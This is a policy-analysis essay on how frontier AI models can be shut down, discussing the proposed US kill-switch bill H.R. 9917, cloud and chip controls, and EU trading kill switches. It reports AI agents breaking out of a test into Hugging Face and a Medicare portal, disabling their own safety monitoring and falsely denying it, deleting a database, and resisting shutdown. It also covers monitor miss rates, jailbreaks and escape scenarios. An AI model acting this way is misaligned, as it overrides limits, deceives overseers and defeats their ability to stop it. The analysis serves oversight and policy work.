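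A developer that controls all the sites can shut the model down without outside help, but it has to stop the model everywhere at once, through the control software that sets how many copies should run. Engineers who have only the controls for their own region cannot do that.

Redundancy matters more if the developer cannot or will not act and somebody else tries to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six responses, after monitoring, revoking credentials, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data centre's operator, and forcing network companies to disconnect the site. Disconnecting the site means blocking every network path into the building, and many private companies own those paths. Cutting grid power may have no effect for some time, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their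 grid connection.

When a power line failed outside Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts moved to backup power in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB, a design company. Officials who cut grid power to stop the machines would also have to shut off the generators and batteries, which requires people inside the building. Colgan and colleagues conclude that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop".

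### Models on other companies' clouds

Many customers reach a frontier model through a company that did not develop it. Fable 5 was available on its first day through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft Foundry and others, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Whether Anthropic alone could shut off access through all of them depends on where the model was running.

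Some resellers only pass requests to a copy of the model that somebody else runs, so their service stops if that copy stops. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) records an example from 1 August, when a fault at an outside provider made Fable 5 unavailable in Copilot until the provider fixed it. A developer can stop such a service without the reseller's help if the requests go to the developer's own machines.

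A cloud company may instead load the weights in its own data centres and sell the model as one of its services. The developer then needs the cloud company's help to stop the model, unless their contract gives the developer its own shutdown control. That help came quickly in June, when Amazon's Bedrock service, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at once, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). GitHub (2026) announced its suspension of the model on 12 June, the day of the order.

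Info-Tech Research Group reports that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back for its own subscribers, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were still waiting. This suggests that each cloud controlled access separately. The clouds had a strong reason to cooperate in June, since Anthropic's request was backed by a national-security order. A developer that wanted to stop its model as a precaution, without such an order, might have to negotiate. It could avoid this by writing a right to suspend the model, with a deadline, into its cloud contracts.

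The hardest version of this case is a copy inside a customer's private network. A bank or a government agency may keep the machines off the internet for security. The developer then cannot send them a command and has to ask the customer to stop the model.

### Agents with work in progress

Programs that an agent launched on other computers, and other actions it triggered through outside tools, can continue after the model is shut down, as A-Team Insight points out. A bank may still be processing a payment, and accounts and passwords that the agent created may still work.

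Cleaning up after the agent requires a record of everything it did. Staff use the record to cancel the credentials at each outside service and ask the owners of affected systems to look for leftover programs. The developer can clean up its own systems but needs other people's help with the rest. The work can continue for weeks after the shutdown. In a later letter to OpenAI about the July intrusion, Casar listed unanswered questions, including where the credentials and data the models took had gone and what had become of them.

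A customer's software can also continue with a different model, because many businesses set up their programs to send requests to a substitute when the usual model fails. The State of AI reports that in June, running sessions on Fable 5 began to fail while new requests quietly fell back to a substitute. If an agent is stopped in the middle of a harmful task, the substitute may read the notes it left and continue the task. The developer can prevent this if the substitute is another of its own models, but if it is a competitor's, only the customer or the competitor can. An emergency order that named only the original model would not cover the substitute.

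### Internal use and training runs

A developer can stop its own training runs and internal experiments without anyone's help. This summer, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Training is technically simple to stop because a run is one large job under one scheduler, and developers save its progress regularly. A sudden stop loses only the work since the last save.

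Everyday internal use is harder to shut down. Researchers may start their own copies of the model, connect to them directly and give agents access to the company's systems, so blocking the customer gateway or revoking customer keys does little. The company has to stop these copies through the control software, and it needs a list of internal jobs as good as the one it keeps for customers.

The harder problem is noticing that a model needs to be stopped. Axios describes a new OpenAI system in which an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when one seems to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have called in its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it made that claim already knowing the details of the incident. According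 to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the company is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, but people make the decision for now.

Anthropic has published less flattering figures about its own monitoring in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several models old. It tested the monitor against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs and that the monitor caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the monitor's miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Still, being able to stop an agent in a minute helps a company little if its monitor doesn't detect the problem.

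### Derivatives, published weights and stolen weights

Customers often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own data for a particular job. This produces a derivative with slightly different weights. The developer can stop a derivative that runs on its own machines, but the derivative may have a different name from the original, and a command to stop every copy of the original could miss it. So the developer needs a record of which models descend from which.

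A developer has less control over a derivative of its model that runs on someone else's machines. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a medium-sized firm licenses the weights of a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the running system, so the developer can stop the agent only with the help of the firm or the data centre.

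A licence could require the firm's software to check in with the developer every day and to stop if it gets no approval. Ordinary software companies do this. The check would help if the firm had made an honest mistake, but anyone who holds the weights can probably remove it.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can withdraw the official download and shut down its own service, but it cannot stop other people's copies and does not know who has them. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

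Stolen weights leave the developer in the same position, although there may be only a few copies at first. If the thief is using a commercial cloud, the cloud company can shut the machines down once somebody identifies them. If the thief is using private hardware, neither the developer nor a cloud company can shut it down. A government may not have time to work out who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national-security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need before they could shape an international response.

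For both published and stolen weights, the developer's useful decisions are the earlier ones about whether to publish and how well to guard the files.

### Stopping a model that has spread

Models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in tests, and researchers have begun to plan for a model that works against the people trying to stop it. Most of this planning work dates from the past 18 months and consists of frameworks and expert judgement rather than experiments.

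The studies agree that acting early is important. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and want developers to prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures.

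Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), they write that shutting down a dangerous system is relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they do not know whether a shutdown is technically possible. Someone would first have to find the copies, for example by tracing their internet addresses, and that too could be "effectively impossible".

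The authors also graded dozens of measures for halting or restricting AI by how close the technology is to use. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. They call the grades preliminary best estimates. These are the ones that bear most directly on a shutdown:

| Measure | Readiness in mid-2025 |
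|---|---|
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data centre, including with kill switches | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Limiting the open release of dangerous models | High |
| Gathering AI chips in registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Controlling use through mechanisms built into chips | Low |
| Locating chips through secure hardware | Low |
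| Making models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

Most of the measures that are ready work while the model is still in a known place, but most of those that could stop a leaked copy are not ready. Even a technologically ready measure may face political hurdles. For example, inspecting every large data centre in the world would require the consent of rival governments.

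Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can halt everything and allow a quick restart, like those stock exchanges use when prices fall sharply. If a system resists, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in planned stages, because the system can adapt to each measure. Automated kill switches are among the mildest responses he lists, and shutting down power and other critical infrastructure is among the most severe.

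Gruetzemacher adds that the people in charge should contain the system first and lift the containment only after removing the threat, since otherwise they would face the same threat again. This rule would apply to any developer, and a company that restarted its model while a stray copy was still running would break it. His framework leaves out detection and verification, which may well be the hardest parts of a real shutdown.

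In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer assessed three options a government could try if everything else failed: shutting down the internet, sending specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue one, and setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. He found serious limits and risks in all three. The pulse's effect is highly uncertain because some equipment is shielded, and the detonation could wreck critical infrastructure and start a nuclear war. He told Hall that stopping an AI system worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

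### Off-switches in chips

Some researchers want to put the control in the hardware, so that a shutdown would not depend on the developer's cooperation. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described one version to Hall. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could then shut down a rogue copy without finding it, by no longer sending the messages.

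In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar mechanism, an "operating license" that would prevent an AI chip from running without valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank said engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also need to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism.

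A chip that needs approval every minute can be stopped almost at once, but it also stops whenever its connection fails for a minute. With a month-long licence, it would keep running through any ordinary fault, but a rogue model could also keep using it for weeks. Withholding a simple licence would stop every program on the chip, not just the model, so the authorities would still need to know which chips to target, or else stop them all.

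New hardware rules would also not affect chips already in use unless their makers could add the control through a software update, and those chips will be able to run today's models for years. Manufacturers may resist as well. In August 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly took the position of "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware", which the newsletter *Kill Switch Or Chaos?* covered at the time. The American kill-switch bills put the duty on companies and do not regulate chips.

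## Staff, drills, reports and notices

H.R. 9917 would require companies to keep "a technical capability", but it does not mention staff, rehearsals or contracts. A company could build every control the bill requires and still take hours to shut down a model because nobody on duty had the authority to order it.

### Authority, staff and rehearsals

To work, a mandate would have to require each company to name someone who can stop a model at any hour, and deputies for when that person is unavailable. These people should be able to act without the chief executive's approval, because switching off a main product is expensive and the people responsible for its sales will want to wait. The company should also decide beforehand who may restart the model.

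The person on duty needs written criteria. For example, an agent that reaches an outside network without permission might justify stopping its run at once, while a burst of suspicious requests might justify suspending a few accounts. Without them, that person has only a few minutes to weigh a definite commercial loss against an uncertain danger. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for internal alerts is one such criterion.

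A shutdown also needs engineers with working logins, security staff who can investigate, and someone to deal with customers and officials. All of them need to know what has already happened. At OpenAI, the staff who handled the July security incident never learned the significance of what one team saw in May. The company needed a shared record of incidents that the next team would read, as well as a duty roster.

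Rehearsals show whether these arrangements work. In the simplest kind, staff talk through an imagined emergency. This can reveal that two managers each expected the other to decide, but not that a password has expired or that a cloud provider can't be reached on a Sunday. To find those faults, the developer has to stop something real, such as an internal copy of the model or a small share of customer traffic. It should also practise moving customers to the fallback model.

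Developers have to extend the same arrangements to cloud partners by contract. Besides a right to suspend the model, a developer would want a contact available at any hour, joint drills, and a promise that the partner will keep its logs and pass notices on to its own customers. Monique Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that large corporate customers do not always know when a vendor has turned on AI features in their software. She advises them to decide how, when and at what level they would intervene, so that they can limit the risk without crippling technology they have paid for.

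CISA might try to require staffing and drills by rule, arguing that a company lacks the required capability if nobody is authorised to use it. A company could reply that Congress required only a "technical" capability. Unless Congress changes the text, it would be safer to put staffing and drills in the voluntary standards.

### What companies have already promised

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supports H.R. 9917, surveyed AI companies in 2025 about their emergency plans. OpenAI answered, "We maintain the ability to rapidly roll back model deployments globally" (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). It had used that ability after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI also described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations.

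The Chinese developer Z.ai reported fuller arrangements, including a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the previous year. It said it had tested a rollback that included internal copies and could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, though that is slow if the model is causing harm. A rollback is also easier to order than a shutdown because customers keep a working service. Both companies' accounts are self-reported.

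Published policies contain less about emergencies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight had conditions for halting development. Most of the promises concern models that the company has not yet released:

| Company | Exact words | When they apply |
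|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | "we will de-deploy the model and replace it" | The model needs stronger safeguards, and interim measures are not enough |
| OpenAI | "halt further development" | A model reaches "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "acceptable level of risk for further development or deployment" | The judgement Google makes once a model reaches a critical capability level |
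| Meta | "we will stop development" | A model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | "we will pause development and deployment" | Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate |
| Amazon | "we will not deploy the model" | A model reaches a critical capability and safeguards fall short |
| G42 | "the model's deployment must be restricted" | G42 cannot achieve the necessary safeguards |
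| xAI | "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" | The highest rate at which a deployed model may answer restricted biology and chemistry questions |

Anthropic promised most plainly to withdraw a model already in use, although Microsoft's and G42's wording could also apply to models in use. None of these passages sets a deadline in hours. OpenAI left the final decision on deployment to "the CEO or a person designated by them", which would let the CEO appoint a duty officer but does not require it. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face incident.

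Anthropic replaced its promise in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In most circumstances, the company now promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". It promises more in a few situations. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make a strong case that the risk is contained.

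Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument concerns long pauses and is a much weaker objection to taking a faulty model offline for a day. A law that bound all the leading developers would also partly address it.

The policy keeps a named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves development and deployment decisions and reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. The officer is the obvious person to insist on suspension rights in a cloud contract. But the policy doesn't set out a procedure for withdrawing a model in an emergency or a programme of drills. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, separately from the system cards that accompany new models. In each report, the company must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This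 could lead it to withdraw the model, but not as quickly as an emergency requires.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leading companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lack "clear decision authority". The index also urges Anthropic to restore its commitments to pause. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, objected to the index's approach, arguing that businesses using its models "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). If so, each of those businesses also needs its own duty officer and drills, because Mistral cannot stop their copies of its models.

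### The 15-day report

The U.S. House bill would require a company to report a covered incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The bill does not list what the report must contain.

Fifteen days is a long reporting deadline for a law about emergencies. Until the company reports, the Secretary may not know of the incident and so could not issue an order. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If the bill had been in force and had covered the incident, the company could have waited until 4 August to report it. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, but a law should not depend on voluntary disclosure. A company with poor monitoring would also report later, because the fifteen days start only when it learns of the incident.

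Other rules require faster reporting. CSIS lists a 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act, and deadlines that vary with severity in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU code allows 2 to 15 days for the first report, then requires updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

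Reporting in stages suits AI incidents because early accounts are often wrong. H.R. 9917's sponsors, for example, misidentified the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Congress could require a short notice within a day or two and a full explanation later.

The bill would exempt nonpublic information in these reports from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. This would probably make companies more candid, but other developers might not hear about a fault their own models share unless CISA warned them.

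### Why a shutdown is not a deletion

After an emergency order, a company must preserve the model's telemetry and weights. Investigators can learn from the telemetry what the model did, then use the weights to run it again in a sealed environment, change the conditions and see whether it repeats the behaviour. They can then test whether a proposed repair works.

Preserving the weights also makes a mistaken order reversible. A company can ask the Secretary or a court to reconsider, but winning would do little good if the company had already destroyed a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

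Because the dangerous model still exists, someone could restart or steal it. A company could probably comply by keeping one well-guarded copy offline and deleting the others, but the bill does not specify how many copies to keep, how to protect them or when the duty ends. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy that if it could not protect a dangerous model from theft, "we will delete model weights", as quoted by METR. A company under an order could not delete the weights, even if it feared theft. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary approve deletion once investigators have finished.

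The duty to preserve telemetry starts too late, because it begins only when the order is issued. OpenAI's staff would not have breached H.R. 9917 when they wiped the agents' message board in early July, since no order existed. A better rule would require a company to save its records as soon as it suspects a covered incident. It would also need to limit how long the company keeps them, because they may include customers' private conversations.

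### Notices, confirmation and inspection

The company must also tell each operator and user of the model, "to the extent practicable", that the government has issued an order and how it might affect them. A hospital could then switch to its backup instead of checking whether its own network had failed. The bill does not require notice before the shutdown, so many customers would learn of the order after losing the service.

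A developer can email its direct customers but often does not know who its other users are. People who reach the model through a reseller or cloud company may be known only to that business, so contracts should require these partners to forward notices. Notices can also do harm. If the order concerns a criminal using the model to attack a power company, notifying every user would warn the criminal. The bill has no explicit exception for such cases, although the word "practicable" may leave some room.

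The company must then confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order, but no particular executive has to sign the confirmation. Requiring the official with shutdown authority to sign it would give that person a strong reason to check with the cloud partners first.

After the company's confirmation, CISA would have to verify compliance with every order by audit or inspection, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing. A company that was slow to confirm would therefore delay this check, though CISA could still open an investigation and issue subpoenas in the meantime. Inspectors may need to visit a cloud company's data centres, and the developer can make that easier by negotiating access in advance.

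### The kill switch in European trading rules

European Union law has required investment firms that use algorithmic trading to keep a kill switch since January 2018. In algorithmic trading, a computer decides matters such as the price, timing or size of an order with little or no human involvement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to be able to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency. Unexecuted orders are instructions to buy or sell that an exchange has received but not yet matched with another party. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for it.

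A kill switch can have more than one control. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm with several trading systems can use a combination of switches and procedures, provided that "a single decision of the investment firm" can withdraw all its orders at once. AI legislators could use the same test, because it suits a model that runs in many places and covers the organisation as well as the software.

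Each firm writes its own policy on when to use the switch, and the regulation does not reserve it for a particular job. Compliance staff must always have either direct access to the switch or a way to contact someone who does, so a trader whose algorithm is going wrong cannot be the only person able to act. The firm must limit how many people have critical access to its systems and monitor what they do.

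Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the firm's monitoring staff at any time. The firm must also periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

Each year, the firm checks that its systems and controls, including the kill switch, can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. It runs these tests without affecting live trading. It also tests its plans for shutting down an algorithm and managing the remaining orders and positions, because a shutdown must not itself cause disorderly trading. Risk managers write an annual compliance report, internal auditors examine it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

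ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that firms consider retesting after they change the logic of a kill switch. It also advises firms that outsource their algorithms to keep the power to suspend them "without dependence on the third-party provider's consent or intervention". An AI developer could include nearly the same clause in its contract with a cloud company.

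Firms do not always follow such rules well. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten trading firms under it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that most kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories left out who was approved to operate the algorithms. In some cases firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls on trades. The review did not report on the kill switch itself, only on the organisation around it. These gaps remained more than seven years after the rules took effect, which suggests that an AI mandate would need regular inspections as well as written duties.

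### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The trading switch does much less. It cancels orders waiting at an exchange, but it does not reverse completed trades or necessarily stop the algorithm from sending new orders. Other parts of the regulation deal with shutting down the algorithm. Every order also goes to a central exchange, which can cancel it on request, whereas an AI agent's commands may go to thousands of unrelated systems, most of which have no arrangement for cancelling them.

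Trouble is also easier to recognise in trading. Firms set numerical limits on prices, order sizes and message volumes, and their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. A developer can count an agent's requests in the same way, but cannot use a simple number to tell a legitimate security test from a break-in. The trading rules also have no provision for an algorithm that hides its actions from the monitor, which is one of the events H.R. 9917 is meant to address.

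A trading firm also has a strong reason to keep its kill switch working, because a runaway algorithm can quickly lose the firm's own money. An AI developer, by contrast, earns money while its model runs, and third parties may bear much of the harm, as Hugging Face did in July. Giving compliance staff access to the switch and having people outside the product team check that it works may therefore matter even more at an AI company than at a trading firm.

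## What would trigger a shutdown order, and who could give it

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident, only one of which requires a minimum amount of harm. All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

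### The four covered incidents

**Interference with a shutdown** means sabotaging or interfering with "a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology". Blocking the command would be a covered incident whether an AI system, a hacker or an angry employee did it. The bill does not specify whose instructions count or how serious the interference must be, so an agent that ignored a customer's stop command for a few seconds might qualify.

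**Deaths or large losses** count when a system does something "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. This is the easiest incident to recognise, but by then the harm has happened. It is less clear whether the wording covers deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, the model does what the criminal wants, but neither its developer nor the company running it intended the attack. The bill mentions operators and users separately elsewhere, so the criminal is probably a user, not an operator. In that case, the attack would count if the losses were large enough.

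**Concealment** means that a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, for example by deleting its own logs. Researchers worry about models that hide dangerous skills by doing badly on safety tests, but the testing exclusion would probably remove this from the definition. Hidden intentions are harder to prove than deleted logs because investigators have to infer them from the model's behaviour and written reasoning.

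**Loss of control** means that a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples:

- disobeying the developer or operator in a context involving critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context";
- altering operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

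The list begins with "including", so other unintended goals could count too. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then admitted that it should have asked first. That might be a loss of control under the bill if the agent was built on a covered model and one company's database is a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. A Secretary is unlikely to shut down a frontier model over one lost database, but the developer would still have to decide whether to report it. The broad definition also gives an official who wants to issue an order many possible grounds.

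### Would the bill cover the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. Whether H.R. 9917 would have applied depends largely on what counts as "outside" structured testing.

OpenAI could argue that the exclusion lasts as long as the test, since the bill does not expressly end it when a system leaves the test environment. The company had given the agents a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which is structured testing in the ordinary sense. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the attack as happening "during internal testing".

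The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real, and OpenAI did not control them. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the models "broke out of a controlled environment", the same phrase the bill uses.

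Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, which would make a controlled environment a condition of "other structured testing" too, although OpenAI might argue that this category is wider and has no such condition. The exclusion's obvious purpose is to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without having to report every instance. That purpose doesn't justify protecting a break-in at a company that never agreed to take part. Some of the agents' earlier misconduct also happened in training runs, which are not obviously tests.

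The sponsors plainly thought the bill covered the incident, since Rep. Ted Lieu's office said it "addresses the problems" that the intrusion caused. But the same sentence describes future incidents involving a "deployed" model, a term that fits a research model in a test less well.

The government's reading is the better one, but OpenAI's is reasonable enough to cause a dispute during an emergency. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion whenever a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. Other companies need the answer too. Lieu writes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems and exploited vulnerabilities during testing.

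The government would then have to show which kind of incident had occurred. Loss of control seems the natural choice, but its definition depends on the system's goal. Lieu himself describes the model as "just trying to finish its homework". OpenAI intended the agents to solve the tasks but not to steal the answers, so a strict reader could conclude that only the method, and not the goal, was unintended.

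The bill's examples suggest the opposite, since a system can alter a safety restriction or subvert a monitor while pursuing an ordinary goal. Adding "or uses a method" to the definition would remove the doubt. Whether the bill covers a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers is a separate question, which depends on the bill's tests for coverage.

### Two other OpenAI incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

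The effects were too minor to meet the test for deaths or large losses. The incident might count as loss of control, because a portal for health data is a high-stakes context and OpenAI presumably did not want its agent to break in. But the bill's example of loss of control requires the system to behave "contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator. If nobody had told the agent to stay out of such systems, the government would have to rely on the bill's general wording about unintended goals. That wording is probably broad enough, unless the agent was taking part in a structured test.

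The definition has no geographical limit, so it would not matter that the breach happened in Australia. The bill would also let the department investigate abroad where other laws allow it. The company would report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the bill would not require anyone to tell the Australian government.

OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

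These cases fit the bill's wording more closely than the Medicare breach does, even though the reported harm was smaller. Weakening a monitor comes close to "subverting" one, and it also looks like altering a safety restriction without authorisation. OpenAI could argue that subversion implies intent and that the agents misunderstood their instructions. But the bill's example about altering restrictions does not imply intent, so a misunderstanding would not be much of a defence. The false denial is a weaker basis for an order, because the bill covers concealment from a monitoring or shutdown "mechanism", and an agent that lies to an employee may not have hidden anything from a mechanism.

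If both cases happened outside testing, the Secretary could probably have issued an order over them. A sensible order would have restricted the agents' permissions and left the model running for everyone else.

### How an order would work

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require independent technical advice or a hearing before the order. Skipping a hearing makes sense in an emergency, but the lack of any duty to give the company written reasons is harder to justify. The Secretary would have to report the determination, the actions ordered and the company's name to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

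The order must be proportionate to the incident and "may include" any of the four actions that companies would have to be able to take. That wording probably allows other measures, such as a pause in training. Lieu describes the principle as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the U.S. House text has no such rule. A court might read one into the word "proportionate", but writing it into the bill would be safer.

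A company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and if no answer came, the petition would fail automatically. A company that filed at the last moment could therefore wait up to seven days from the order for an outcome.

The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. The bill does not appear to require the company to petition the Secretary first, so it could go to court the same day. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and the bill does not prevent that, although judges may hesitate if officials say lives are at risk. Only the company that received the order can seek this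 review. A hospital or software firm that had lost a vital service would have to find another way to sue.

The order would have no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for lifting it. A company that needed three months to repair its model would by then have missed both deadlines and would have no formal way to ask for the order to end. An order that lapsed after 30 days unless the Secretary renewed it would solve this problem.

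An emergency order would work quickly only if the company cooperated. If it refused, the Secretary could fine it for each day of delay and ask the Attorney General to sue. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state authorities could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system. They think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

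The government has already used trade law to force one company to withdraw its models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

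Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find.

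On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter requiring the company to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

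The department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. Officials had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

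The law probably does not reach that far. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model's weights, which stay on the servers. Commerce could have argued that the model's answers were controlled technology. A Harvard Law Review essay describes the export regulations as "a strained fit" and notes that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

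No court settled the question before the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It told the court that losing the models was eroding its viability as a business.

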